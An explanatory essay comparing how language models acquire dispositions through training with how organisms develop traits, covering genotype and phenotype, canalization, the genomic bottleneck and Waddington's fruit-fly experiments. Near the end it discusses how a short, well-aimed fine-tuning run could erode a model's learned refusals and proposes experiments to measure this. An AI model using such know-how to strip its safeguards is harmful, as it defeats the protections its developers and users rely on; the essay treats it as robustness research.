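# Why Learned Behaviour Is Not Written in Code: Training Compared with Biological Development

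## Genes, development and traits, and how a language model is trained

A large language model is a computer program that continues and answers text. Its developers write a training program and run it on a very large amount of text, rather than writing the model's behaviour directly. The training program specifies the layers of a network, a formula that scores the network's errors, and a rule for adjusting the network after each score. It contains no line about when to refuse a request, yet the trained model declines when a user asks how to make a nerve agent, even if none of its developers thought of that phrasing.

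Biologists have dealt with a similar gap for much longer. A fertilised egg contains DNA and no miniature animal, yet an animal grows from it. Since the early twentieth century, biologists have dealt with this by distinguishing between what an organism inherits (its genotype), how it grows (development) and the traits it ends up with (its phenotype). In the 1940s they added the idea of canalization, in which some traits come out the same even when something disturbs their development.

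### How a model acquires its behaviour

A neural network is a long calculation. Text goes in as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each converted into numbers. The network multiplies and adds these numbers, layer after layer, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The *weights* are the numbers it multiplies by, and a large model has billions of them. The *architecture* is the layout of the calculation: the number and width of the layers, and which positions in the text can influence which others. Engineers choose the architecture, but they don't choose the weights one by one. The weights start out random, so at first the network produces gibberish.

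Training needs a single number, the *loss*, that is high when the network predicts badly. For text, the loss is usually the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. A token given a probability of one half adds about 0.69 to the sum before averaging, and a token given a probability of one in a hundred adds about 4.6.

*Gradient descent* is the procedure that brings the loss down. For each weight the program works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Then it moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

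w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L(w) for the list of slopes, and η for the size of the step. The program estimates the slopes from a small batch of text, takes a step, and repeats this many times with new batches. Some parts of training are random, mainly the starting weights and the order of the batches, and a number called the *random seed* fixes them. Two runs with the same program and data but different seeds end with different weights, though the two models may predict text about equally well.

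Developers usually train a model in stages, each starting from the previous stage's weights. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict general text, such as web pages, books and computer code. It picks up grammar, facts and much else because these help with prediction. Some developers then add *midtraining*, in which the model continues to predict text, but from a narrower set of documents whose content they want it to learn. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate example answers from a smaller, chosen dataset, and it starts to behave like an assistant. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers instead of imitating examples. A scoring procedure rewards some answers more than others, and the update makes answers like the more highly rewarded ones more likely.

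Refusals come mainly from the last two stages. A fine-tuning dataset may pair harmful requests with polite refusals, and a scoring procedure may reward the model for declining. Developers therefore do put refusal into the model, but they do so by supplying examples, perhaps along with documents describing the conduct they want, and the training program handles all of it as text to predict or answers to score. Nothing in the program specifies which chemistry questions the model will answer and which it will decline, and the data doesn't specify this for most of the questions people will ask. The model has acquired a *disposition*, a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across a class of situations, which depends on weights that no one set by hand.

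### Johannsen's beans and Alberch's map

The Danish plant physiologist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the terms "genotype" and "phenotype" in a 1909 textbook and developed them in a 1911 paper, "The Genotype Conception of Heredity". They came from his work with barley and beans. The common bean mostly fertilises itself, so the descendants of a single plant form what Johannsen called a pure line, with almost uniform heredity. He measured the seeds in every generation. Peirson recounts in *Wilhelm Johannsen's Genotype-Phenotype Distinction* that a plant's line predicted its seeds better than its mother plant's traits did.

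That counts against the old and natural idea that parents pass their traits on to their offspring, which Johannsen rejected. In the 1911 paper, quoted in The Finch and Pea's *One of world's best ideas* (2014), he wrote that an organism's personal qualities "do not at all cause the qualities of its offspring". Parent and offspring resemble each other because both developed from the same kind of inherited material. His diagram of five pure lines shows why this had been so hard to see. Beans with the same genotype vary in length, and the lines overlap so heavily that beans of the same length can have different genotypes, so a bean's length seldom shows which line it came from.

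The meanings of "genotype" and "phenotype" have changed since Johannsen used them. His phenotype was a statistic, the value around which a group's measurements cluster, and he refused to speculate about what genes were made of. *The Genotype/Phenotype Distinction* (Dietrich and DiMarco, 2026) gives the meanings that are now most common: the genotype is a type of hereditary material, mostly DNA, and the phenotype is a set of characteristics, which can include how an animal moves and behaves.

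Johannsen placed development between the genotype and the phenotype, as the process that turns one into the other under the influence of the environment. For decades evolutionary theorists mostly treated development as something they did not need to examine. The biologist Pere Alberch objected. In *From genes to phenotype*, Alberch (1991) wrote that development in evolutionary genetics is "the function that maps the genotype onto the phenotype", and he proposed to study the mathematical properties of that function. Biologists now call the rule that assigns a phenotype to each genotype the genotype–phenotype map.

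Different genotypes can produce the same trait. Dietrich and DiMarco describe a simple case, the coat colour of mammals. One gene affects how pigment is distributed in the hair, another affects whether the pigment is black or brown, and a third codes for an enzyme needed for any colour. If the third gene is defective, the coat is white regardless of the other two, so many different genotypes produce a white coat.

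Alberch pictured the quantities that govern development, such as how fast cells divide, as the axes of a space in which each phenotype occupies a region. In *Genotype–phenotype mapping and the end of the ‘genes as blueprint’ metaphor*, Pigliucci explains that the size of a region indicates how much disturbance the phenotype can withstand, whether from a mutation or from the environment. Close to a region's boundary, a small change in one quantity is enough to produce a different phenotype. A population deep inside a region will therefore look uniform, while one near the boundary will vary.

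Alberch's own evidence came from salamanders and frogs. Salamander species that lose a toe during evolution tend to lose the last one, while frogs tend to lose the first. He and a colleague, Gale, treated the embryonic limbs of both with a substance that blocks cell division, which left fewer cells to build the foot. The frogs then mostly lacked the first toe and the salamanders the outer ones, much as in evolution. In both groups, the toes that form last disappear first. Because the two groups form their toes in different orders, the same treatment removed different toes. Galis and colleagues have disputed the account, arguing that evolution removes toes by destroying rudiments that have already formed. Nuño de la Rosa and Müller, in *The legacy and evolvability of Pere Alberch’s ideas*, reply that this doesn't answer Alberch's question of why the two groups lose different toes. The reply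 seems fair, although it doesn't show that toes were lost in evolution the same way as in the experiment.

### One genotype in two environments

Plants that grow from cuttings can show the effect of the environment, because an experimenter can grow the same genotype in several places at once. In the 1940s Clausen, Keck and Hiesey cut young yarrow plants (*Achillea*) into three pieces each and grew one piece at low, one at medium and one at high elevation in the Sierra Nevada of California. According to Dietrich and DiMarco's summary, one genotype grew taller than all the others and flowered at low elevation, but at medium elevation it was the shortest and did not flower. The plants' growth in one environment showed no correlation with their growth in another, so no one could have predicted the second result from the first.

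A genotype's *reaction norm* is the set of phenotypes it produces across a range of environments. Richard Woltereck introduced the concept in 1909 to describe water fleas whose shape varied with the amount of algae available as food. Johannsen at first equated the genotype with the reaction norm and only later distinguished them.

A line of notation keeps these ideas in order. Write

P = D(G, E, ε)

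where P is the phenotype, G the genotype, E the sequence of environments that the organism passes through, and D development. The last term, ε, stands for chance events inside cells. Hold E still and vary G, and the result is a genotype–phenotype map for that environment. Hold G still and vary E, and the result is a reaction norm. Chance needs its own term because G and E together do not settle the outcome. Dietrich and DiMarco give the example of a fly with six bristles on its right side and eight on its left. Both sides have the same genes and, on any usual meaning of the word, the same environment.

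### Canalization

Every species of the fruit fly *Drosophila* has three simple light receptors, called ocelli, in a triangle on top of the head. If something disturbs the flies' development badly enough, a few have two or fewer. Maynard Smith and Sondhi reported in 1960 that when breeders select such flies as parents over many generations, they eventually get a line that reliably has two ocelli without any disturbance. The genetic differences must have been present in the normal flies from the start, masked by development. Genetic differences whose effects appear only when development is disturbed are called *cryptic variation*.

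The masking is an instance of canalization, which is reduced sensitivity of a developmental outcome to a specified kind of disturbance. The British biologist Conrad Waddington coined the term in 1942 and supported the idea with fruit-fly experiments. Wagner, Booth and Bagheri-Chaichian (1997), in *A population genetic theory of canalization*, distinguish two kinds by the source of the disturbance. *Genetic canalization* is insensitivity to mutations, so that, in the notation above, P hardly changes when G changes. *Environmental canalization* is insensitivity to outside conditions, so that P hardly changes when E changes. As *The phenotypic variance gradient* explains, researchers assess environmental canalization by raising individuals of one genotype in different environments. To assess genetic canalization, they raise different genotypes in one environment.

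A trait that is shielded from the environment may not also be shielded from mutations. In mathematical models by Wagner and colleagues, selection that favours an intermediate value of a trait also favours genes that shield the trait from the environment. Shielding against mutations is harder to evolve, because selection for it works only while the population contains plenty of genetic variation, and very strong selection on the trait uses that variation up. The researchers conclude that the traits that matter most for survival need not be the most canalized.

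Even for one kind of disturbance, which of two systems counts as more canalized can depend on the measure. Kadelka (2026), in *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks*, compares two hypothetical rules for switching on a gene, each with five on/off inputs. Under the first rule, the gene is on if the first input is on or if an odd number of the other four are. Under the second, it is on if at least two of the five are. A single input can settle the outcome under the first rule but not under the second, so only the first is canalizing by the classical definition. A newer measure also counts how often groups of inputs together settle the outcome, and the second rule scores higher on it, 0.426 against 0.336. Calling something "canalized" is therefore not very informative unless one also specifies the outcome, the disturbance and the measure.

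Some biologists reserve the word for buffering that evolved by natural selection, and call the rest "genetic buffering". The wider definition, which covers both kinds, suits a comparison with trained models better because an experimenter can measure sensitivity without knowing how it arose.

"Plasticity" is the word most likely to cause confusion between the two fields. In biology it means that the outcome depends on the environment. Yarrow that grows tall in one place and short in another is plastic, and *Chaperones, Canalization, and Evolution of Animal Forms* treats plasticity as the opposite of canalization. In machine learning it means a network's capacity to keep learning. A network that has "lost plasticity" has become bad at learning new things in general, but any particular behaviour it has may or may not be well protected.

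### Two questions about trained models

Separating genotype, development and phenotype may help clarify how architecture, training data and optimization (the repeated adjustment of the weights) jointly produce a model's dispositions. People who train models can hold one factor still while varying another, as biologists do, and can do so more easily than biologists who grow yarrow. The separation is useful if it leads model trainers to causes they would otherwise have missed or attributed to the wrong factor.

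The other question, and the harder test, is whether canalization predicts which behaviours resist further training and which respond to it. Calling a behaviour canalized after it has survived training explains nothing. To test a prediction, researchers need to measure beforehand how well a specific behaviour withstands a specific disturbance, then run a stage of training that could prove the prediction wrong. It also matters whether further training is more like a mutation or a change in environment. That depends on what counts as a model's genome, which researchers disagree about.

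## Which part of a trained model corresponds to the genome

The two obvious candidates for a model's genome are the training code with the random starting weights, and the trained weights. The code and starting weights exist before the model can do anything, much as a fertilised egg's DNA exists before the animal. If they are the genome, training is development and the trained model is the grown organism. The trained weights resemble a genome because developers copy them from one model to the next. If the trained weights are the genome, training is more like evolution, and development is only the calculation that turns weights and a prompt into an answer. Some researchers think the training data contribute so much that looking for a single genome is a mistake.

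| | Code as genome | Weights as genome | No single genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genotype | Training code and starting weights | Trained weights | None: code, data and weights all contribute |
| Development | Training | Running the network on a prompt | Everything from data to behaviour |
| Environment | Training data | The prompt | No sharp line between it and the other causes |
| Phenotype | The trained model's dispositions | The model's outputs | The model's behaviour |
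| Further training | A later environment | A directed change of genotype | One more contribution |

### The training code as genome

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that the genome corresponds to the code. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.) In his example of a program that learns to play Pac-Man, the human genome corresponds to the repository of code for training and running the player, a person's lifetime of learning corresponds to training, and an adult's way of thinking and acting corresponds to the trained player. The engineers who wrote the code take the place of evolution.

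Byrnes gives a reason for assigning that role to engineers. Automated search works best for programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated for people to design, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run but rest on a few simple principles, so people can design them. When Byrnes was writing, people had designed all the well-known ones.

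The starting weights are hard to classify. They are present from the beginning, as a genome is, but they are random, and no one selected them for their effects. An experimenter can treat a new random seed either as a new genotype or as part of the chance term ε, but has to say which.

Treating the code as the genome makes it easier to see how a behaviour can depend on the code without appearing in it. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, makes the corresponding argument about people in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). The genome can't make people fear death by specifying a circuit that fires whenever they think about it. The circuit would have to connect to the neurons that represent death, but people learn that concept, and DNA can't specify in advance which neurons will represent it. A programmer who wants an AI to value trees has the same difficulty,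 because no one knows before training where in the network the concept of a tree will be. The genome could specify a detector for cute faces, because the detector could connect to cells in the retina, which are in predictable places. Turner concludes that the genome specifies fairly simple machinery, such as learning rules and sources of reward, and that most human values come from learning.

The genome might be able to wire circuits to learned concepts if those concepts always ended up in the same place relative to one another. Turner answers that people blind from birth develop very different functional areas in the brain. An inherited circuit wired to the usual place would miss its target in them, yet they care about other people. Turner first put the chance that evolution had found some other way around the problem below 4%, then raised it to 8% and later lowered it to 3%.

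Commenters on the essay proposed better ways around the problem. One pointed out that animals regulated hunger and other bodily states long before they had complex brains, so learned concepts could become connected to those older circuits. Another suggested that an inherited circuit only has to detect a rough stand-in for a concept at the right age, as when a young bird imprints on its parent. The second suggestion has a close counterpart in training. Developers can't locate the concept of harm in an untrained network, but they can write a procedure that scores the model's answers, which always come out in the same place.

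*The heritability of human values* criticises Turner's position using evidence from behaviour genetics, which studies how much genetic differences account for differences between people. This evidence is compatible with Turner's conclusion. Similarly, changing the learning rate in a training script can make two models behave differently, even though the line that sets it doesn't describe any behaviour.

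### How much a genome or a script can hold

The human genome has about 3.2 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and holds at most 2 bits, so the whole genome holds at most 6.4 billion bits, or 0.8 gigabytes. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) compares a capacity of about this size with the wiring of the human brain. If the brain has 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each, identifying the target of each connection takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. A full list of the connections would then take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 580,000 times what the genome can hold. *Lost in translation* uses an estimate of only one bit per connection, which still makes the list about 16,000 times too long. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and its genome has ample room for such a list.

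A language model with 7 billion weights might be trained by a 20-kilobyte script. At 16 bits each, the weights fill 14 gigabytes, 700,000 times the size of the script. The closeness to Zador's ratio is a coincidence. Including, say, 100 megabytes of software libraries that the script uses reduces the ratio to about 140.

These figures show that the genome can't list all the brain's connections and that the script doesn't list the weights. But the connections and weights need not come entirely from experience or data, because short rules can produce large structures. Zador's simplest example is a grid of any size in which each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours. A more interesting example is the rule "given the rules of Go, find the network that plays it as well as possible", which takes one sentence to state and needs no record of human games.

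The figures also measure capacity, which can be much larger than what a network needs. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) points out that engineers can often remove 90% of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy. The budget also can't settle whether the code or the weights are the genome, because it is based on the assumption that the code is the genome. If the weights are the genome instead, the genome is the full 14 gigabytes and the gap disappears.

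For language models, there is a separate and better reason to credit the data. At about four bytes per token, a trillion tokens of text take up 4 terabytes, nearly 300 times as much as the weights. The same training script run on random characters would produce a model that knew no facts. Animal behaviour is harder to attribute to data, since a colt can walk within hours of birth and a spider hatches ready to hunt.

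### A small genome for a large network

Zador proposes that evolution has compressed what animals need at birth into wiring rules. He calls the mismatch between genome and wiring the *genomic bottleneck*, and suggests that it may be an advantage, because rules short enough to fit in the genome are more likely to be general.

Shuvaev and colleagues, Zador among them, tested the idea with two networks. The p-network (for "phenotype") does the task. The much smaller g-network (for "genome") holds the rules for wiring it. Each neuron in the p-network has a label made of binary digits. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair fills in the whole p-network. The researchers trained the p-network on its task for a while, trained the g-network to reproduce the resulting weights as well as its size allowed, and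 then overwrote the p-network with the g-network's version. They repeated this cycle 500 times in the simplest experiment. The goal was to minimise

J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

where E₀(G) is the p-network's error before any learning of its own, H(G) is the complexity of the g-network, and γ sets how much complexity counts. In practice they fixed the size of the g-network and minimised the error.

For recognising handwritten digits, the p-network had 636,010 parameters and the g-network had 1,973, a 322-fold compression. With weights generated by the g-network and no further training, the p-network labelled 94% of new digits correctly. An ordinary network scores about 10% with random weights and 98% after full training. At 1,038-fold compression, the p-network still scored 79%. Shuffling the generated weights reduced accuracy to chance, so the g-network had captured more than the overall distribution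 of the weights.

Compression also sometimes helped with new tasks. Rules from the digits slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothing, but rules from colour photographs helped a network learn to read house numbers. The researchers used the g-network to fill in only the first layer of that network, which then reached 50% accuracy in about 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 when they copied the uncompressed layer. In a running task, ordinary training typically produced a simulated cheetah that tumbled on its head or slid along on its back. Networks that started from a g-network learned only conventional running, and they adapted faster when the researchers raised gravity by half.

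Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure in effect writes what is learned back into the genome, which animals can't do. The experiment is still good evidence that a small set of rules can specify a network that works from the start. It also exposes a weakness in treating the training code as a genome. The g-network is small, like a training script, but it has been optimised until the network it specifies works from the start. The script of a typical language model hasn't been optimised in this way, and the model begins by producing gibberish.

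An inherited starting point can also help without showing any benefit at first. The g-networks gave a head start on the photographs but did not speed up learning after that. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, combined simulated selection with learning and found nearly the reverse. Their evolved networks started out no better than an unoptimised baseline but quickly reached their best performance with further training. The journal's editors call the evidence incomplete. If the finding holds, testing a network before further training may miss much of what it has inherited.

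### The trained weights as genome

Zador also suggests renaming supervised learning in neural networks "supervised evolution", a name about as accurate, or inaccurate, as the present one. Animals acquire their abilities through evolution and learning during life. Training has to do the work of both, and it stores all the results in the same weights.

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, thinks researchers should study those changes as evolutionary biologists study the history of a species. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she warns that some structures in a trained model may be vestigial, left over from an earlier stage. For example, networks that classify images often have neurons that respond strongly only to one class, such as cats, but performance improved when researchers intervened in training to prevent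 such neurons from forming.

Evolution and training also share some mathematics. In 1979 the biologist Russell Lande described how a population's average traits respond to selection:

Δz̄ = Vβ

Here β lists how strongly selection favours an increase in each trait, and V, which biologists usually write as G, records how much heritable variation each trait has and which traits vary together. One small step of gradient descent changes a network's outputs f by approximately

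Δf ≈ −ηK∇L(f)

where ∇L(f) lists how the loss changes with each output, and K records how easily the outputs move, and which move together, when the weights change. In both equations, a push on one trait can drag others along. That may be part of the reason why training a model to write insecure code can change its answers to unrelated questions.

*Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, by Grimmer, derives a further likeness between evolution and training. In its model, a single lineage under mutation and selection follows a noisy version of gradient ascent on the logarithm of fitness. Yet Grimmer treats the starting weights and the learning rule, not the trained weights, as the genome. Evolution adjusts them between lifetimes, and ordinary training happens within one lifetime. The mathematics of evolution is therefore compatible with either choice of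 genome.

Biologists have also drawn the comparison in the other direction. Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, describes natural selection as encoding learned information in the genome. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, compare the genome to part of an autoencoder, a neural network with two halves. The encoder reduces a picture to a short list of numbers called latent variables, and the decoder turns such a list back into a picture. After training on many pictures of horses, the decoder can also produce new ones. In their analogy, evolution is the encoder, the DNA sequence holds the latent variables, and the developing embryo is the decoder. They call the result a *generative model* of the organism, meaning a compressed description and the means of producing new examples from it.

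Mitchell and Cheney prefer to compare the genome to a network's weights rather than to a blueprint, because stretches of DNA don't match parts of a body the way parts of a blueprint match parts of a building. DNA directly specifies the make-up of proteins and how strongly various molecules bind to one another. Together, these binding strengths work like weights, making some paths of development much more likely than others. If this is right, a genome is more like a set of trained weights than a script written by an engineer.

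The analogy is weakest at the decoder, as Mitchell and Cheney partly concede. An autoencoder's decoder is complete before it receives the latent variables, while an embryo builds its decoder as it develops, with new cell types reading DNA that earlier cells could not. A language model builds nothing comparable when it answers a prompt. It uses its weights without changing them, so under this correspondence there is hardly any development to study.

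The main argument for treating the weights as the genome is that they can be inherited. But a developer who fine-tunes a copy of a model passes on everything the original has learned, whereas Johannsen held that a bean plant's own qualities have no effect on its offspring. Zador also notes that a network that starts from another network's weights usually receives most or all of them, while an animal receives only what fits in its genome.

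The choice has mattered in forecasting. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when AI would transform the world included a "genome anchor", which used the size of the human genome as a guide to the number of weights a model would need. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes doubts that this anchor is useful and refers readers to his table, which matches the genome with code. If the table is right, the size of the genome is a clue to the length of the program and has little to do with the number of weights.

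### Training data and the case against a single genome

A model's knowledge of the world comes from its training data, rather than from its code or weights. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that patterns in the data shape the structures that form inside a model, and that those structures determine how it behaves on new inputs. The paper also points out that most methods for making models do what people want work by changing the data. Developers therefore usually shape a model's internal structures indirectly, and they understand those structures poorly.

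The middle matters because the data don't settle the outcome. Two networks can have the same loss on the training data, compute their answers differently, and disagree on new inputs. Even if the intended behaviour fits the data best, training may favour something simpler. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues illustrate this with a result from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models such as neural networks learn. Suppose one solution is simple and slightly inaccurate, and another is accurate and complex. Bayesian inference on *n* examples favours the simple one roughly as long as

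n / ln n < Δλ / Δℓ

where Δℓ is the simple solution's extra loss per example and Δλ is the other solution's extra complexity. If Δℓ is 0.01 and Δλ is 10, the simple solution wins until there are about 9,100 examples. The result concerns Bayesian inference, and gradient descent may behave differently. There is some evidence that it behaves similarly: Carroll and colleagues trained small networks that first approached a simpler, general solution and later moved to a more complex one that relied on memorising.

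Proponents of developmental systems theory, a school of thought in biology, would approve of spreading the credit in this way. Susan Oyama, and later Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray, rejected the idea that genes hold the instructions for an organism while everything else plays a supporting role. Mitchell and Cheney summarise their view as treating the genome as a resource that the developing organism draws on. An older dispute shows why this view appealed to people. Konrad Lorenz attributed the pecking of newly hatched chicks to innate forces. Daniel Lehrman replied, in a passage that Turner quotes, that pecking can be traced back to movements the chick makes inside the egg, and that calling it innate "adds nothing to an understanding of the developmental process".

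Mitchell and Cheney find developmental systems theory "decidedly vague". It can also make people overlook differences that experiments detect easily. For example, Zador describes two species of deer mice that dig different burrows. Young mice raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig the burrows of their biological parents, so the difference between mice with the same upbringing comes from their genes. Similarly, it is often impossible to say how much of a language model's behaviour comes from the data, because the effect of the data depends on the code. But there is always an answer to how the behaviour would change if the data changed and the code stayed the same, and we don't have to agree on which part is the genome to find it.

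### Whether training resembles evolution or learning at all

A sceptic could reject the whole comparison. Children learn from far less data than networks do. Zador mentions a system that learned to answer questions about pictures from more than ten million labelled examples. A child would have to ask a question every few seconds for a year, without sleeping, to get that many. Evolution isn't an obvious match either. Mutations are mostly blind and affect the brain only through the genome, while gradient descent calculates which way to change each weight. Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that most of what an animal learns in its lifetime is lost to the next generation, while a model in training keeps building on what it has already learned. Pope is disputing a prediction that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead as human abilities did.

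Byrnes replies in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, revised in 2026, that over 90% of the human brain by volume, including the whole cortex, may start out like an untrained network and do nothing useful until it has learned something. This part still inherits learning rules, large-scale wiring and settings such as learning rates. The brainstem and hypothalamus work from birth and supply much of the guidance for its learning. The proposal fits some evidence that newborns' movements depend mainly on regions below the cortex, but Byrnes admits that this evidence is hard to interpret because babies may already have learned things in the womb.

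Grimmer answers the mismatch in data by counting the words our ancestors heard. At 20,000 words a day for 100,000 years, an unbroken line of parents and children would have heard 730 billion words. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on about 300 billion tokens. The totals are comparable, but very little of what those ancestors heard could have reached their descendants' genes. *Selection As Noisy Channel* gives an upper bound on the information that selection adds per generation. In nats, each about 1.44 bits, the bound is ½ ln(1 + SNR), where SNR is the ratio of signal to noise. Even if the signal were a million times stronger than the noise, the bound would be about 10 bits per generation, or about 5 kilobytes over the roughly 4,000 generations in Grimmer's estimate.

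*Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* defends the evolution analogy by listing facts about networks that the analogy would have predicted. For example, a network can fit its training data too closely and fail elsewhere, as a species can adapt to one niche and do badly outside it. A network that learns a new task can also forget an old one. The parallels are fair, but engineers knew about both problems without help from biology, so these parallels support the analogy less than a new prediction would.

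The sceptic is right that one can't infer what training will do from what evolution or childhood did. Studying canalization depends less on the resemblance, because an experimenter can disturb a model in a specified way and measure how much a behaviour changes, whether or not training is like growing up. Which part of the model we treat as the genome affects which disturbance to use.

### Further training as a new environment or a changed genome

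If the code is the genome, fine-tuning puts the same organism in a later environment. The relevant property is then environmental canalization, which can be measured by varying the training data and seeing whether the behaviour still appears. Timing should matter too, since many animals have periods in early life when experience has unusually large effects. This fits Saphra's claim that small events early in training can push a model in a direction it can't recover from.

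If the weights are the genome, fine-tuning changes the genotype, and the relevant property is genetic canalization, a trait's robustness to genetic change. This can be tested by changing the weights slightly and checking whether the behaviour persists, though the usual change, adding random noise, could give misleading results. Gradient descent moves the weights in directions that lower the loss, so fine-tuning is more like selective breeding than mutation by radiation. A behaviour might persist after almost any random change of a given size and still disappear after an equally large change in the direction that fine-tuning takes.

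A behaviour can be strongly canalized by one measure and weakly canalized by the other. For example, a model might learn to refuse dangerous requests under every mixture of training data its developers try, even though its refusals depend on a narrow feature of the weights that a small, well-aimed change would remove. Refusal would then be strongly canalized against varied data, which suggests it would outlast fine-tuning, but weakly canalized against directed changes to the weights, which suggests a short run of fine-tuning should erode it. The models of Wagner and colleagues allow for the same difference in organisms. Researchers could test which measure better predicts the effect of fine-tuning by ranking several behaviours on both, fine-tuning the model on data that work against all of them, and comparing each ranking with what remains.

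## Waddington's fruit flies: how resistance to disturbance was demonstrated

To rank behaviours by how well they withstand disturbance, researchers need to see differences that don't show in normal conditions. Waddington found a way to do this with fruit flies in the early 1950s. His flies all developed normal wings at normal temperatures, but when he overheated the pupae, some developed abnormal wings and others did not. Breeding from the two groups showed that the difference was partly genetic.

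### The crossveinless experiment

Two short crossveins connect the long veins of a fruit fly's wing. In *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character*, Waddington (1953) used a wild strain from Edinburgh whose crossveins were intact when the flies were raised normally. He kept pupae at 40 °C for four hours, 17 to 23 hours after they had formed their cases. Of the 2,213 flies he examined, 747 (33.8%) had a damaged or missing posterior crossvein. He called all 747 crossveinless, even those with only a small gap in the vein. Biologists call such an abnormality a *phenocopy* because it looks like the effect of a mutation but comes from the environment.

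Waddington then bred two lines, one only from crossveinless flies and the other only from flies whose wings had stayed normal despite the heat. He heated the pupae of both lines in every generation. After four generations he found that pupae were most sensitive between 21 and 23 hours, and from then on he heated them only at that age.

| Generation | Crossveinless after heating, line bred for the trait | Crossveinless after heating, line bred against it |
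|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.8% | 33.8% |
| 4 | 36.0% | 18.4% |
| 5 (new timing) | 62.2% | 34.1% |
| 10 | 70.7% | 23.5% |
| 16 | 84.9% | 6.7% |
| 21 | 96.9% | 27.0% |
| 23 | 96.7% | 13.6% |

The line bred against the trait rebounded after generation 16, and Waddington could not explain why.

In every generation of the line bred for the trait, Waddington also raised some pupae without heating them. All of these had normal wings until generation 14, when a few crossveinless flies appeared. By generation 16, they made up 1–2% of the unheated flies. He bred from them and obtained four lines in which 67–95% of the flies were crossveinless at an ordinary 25 °C. He used the term *genetic assimilation* for this change, in which an abnormality that first required a heat shock came to develop without it.

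### Why the flies did not inherit the effects of heat

Waddington attributed the result to cryptic variation, as with the fruit flies that lost ocelli. The founding flies already carried different gene variants that made the crossvein easier or harder to disrupt, and the heat shock exposed these differences. Breeding from the affected flies then combined more of the variants that made disruption easier, until some flies had enough of them to lose the crossvein without heat. The result looks like the inheritance of acquired characters, the old idea that changes to a parent's body during its life pass to its offspring, but Waddington's explanation does not require such inheritance.

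*Evolution of genetic assimilation* gives a more exact version of this explanation, in which a fly loses its crossvein if the level of some factor in its body exceeds a threshold, and heat lowers that threshold. Selection raises the average level of the factor until some flies exceed the threshold even without heat.

Waddington's figures give a rough estimate of how rare crossveinless flies would have been in the founding strain without heat, assuming that the factor follows a bell curve whose width stays the same. In generation 16, 84.9% of heated flies were crossveinless, so the average fly was about 1.0 standard deviation above the heated threshold. About 1.5% of unheated flies were crossveinless, so the average fly was about 2.2 standard deviations below the normal threshold. Heat therefore lowered the threshold by about 3.2 standard deviations. The average founding fly was 0.4 standard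 deviations below the heated threshold and therefore 3.6 below the normal one, so only about one unheated founding fly in 7,000 would have been crossveinless. The change of timing makes this figure imprecise, but a trait this rare can seem entirely absent from a strain that has the genes for it.

The line bred against the trait is the best evidence that heat alone didn't make the trait hereditary. Its ancestors had received the same heat shocks, yet its unheated flies were never crossveinless. Waddington also pointed out that selection had begun to work at once, so the genetic differences must have been there early on. *Selection of the genetic basis of an acquired character* (Waddington, 1951), a preliminary note, dates the first unheated crossveinless flies to generation 12 and describes the trait as probably due to one gene. Later crosses showed that many genes contributed. If the variants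 of these genes had all arisen as new mutations during the experiment, each mutation would have had to occur in many flies at once to spread so quickly through such large populations.

Waddington expected selection to canalize the new wing as well, so that it would develop as reliably as the old one, but the evidence for this is weaker. The founding strain had normal wings at both 18 °C and 25 °C, but in one assimilated line, 68% of flies were crossveinless at 25 °C and 100% at 18 °C. The new trait was hereditary but still sensitive to ordinary changes of temperature. It appeared more often at the lower temperature, although heat had originally produced it.

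Later researchers have disagreed about where the genetic differences came from. Fanti and Piacentini (2017), in *Canalization by Selection of de Novo Induced Mutations*, report a repeat of the procedure in which every fixed mutation they examined was new. The mutations were deletions of DNA or insertions of *transposons*, which are stretches of DNA that can move or copy themselves to new places in the genome. On this account, heat both alters the wings and causes mutations, and selection picks out mutations that happen to have the same effect, so the flies still don't inherit the altered wing itself.

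Sabarís, Schuettengruber and colleagues (2025), in *A mechanistic basis for genetic assimilation in natural fly populations*, reached the opposite conclusion with a related trait, extra wing veins. They used four inbred strains and a mixture of all four. From the eighth generation onward, the trait persisted in the mixture without heat, and it became more common with further selection. The researchers sequenced the DNA of 100 flies from each population and found no new transposon insertion above 50% frequency in the assimilated lines. The few above 10% were not in or near any gene that seemed relevant. But an insertion already present in the founders, in the gene *Cad96Ca*, had become much more common, and reducing that gene's activity in other flies gave them extra veins. So pre-existing variation can be enough for assimilation, although neither study shows which source supplied the variants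 in Waddington's own flies.

### Hsp90 and the moving genes

Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold, may help explain how normal development hides genetic differences. Many of the proteins it helps fold carry signals during development. In 1998, Suzannah Rutherford and Susan Lindquist reported that fruit flies with a defective copy of the Hsp90 gene developed abnormal eyes, wings, legs and other parts. The abnormalities differed between strains, which suggested that each strain had its own hidden genetic variants. After some generations of selection, the abnormalities appeared even without the Hsp90 defect, much as the abnormality in Waddington's flies came to appear without heat.

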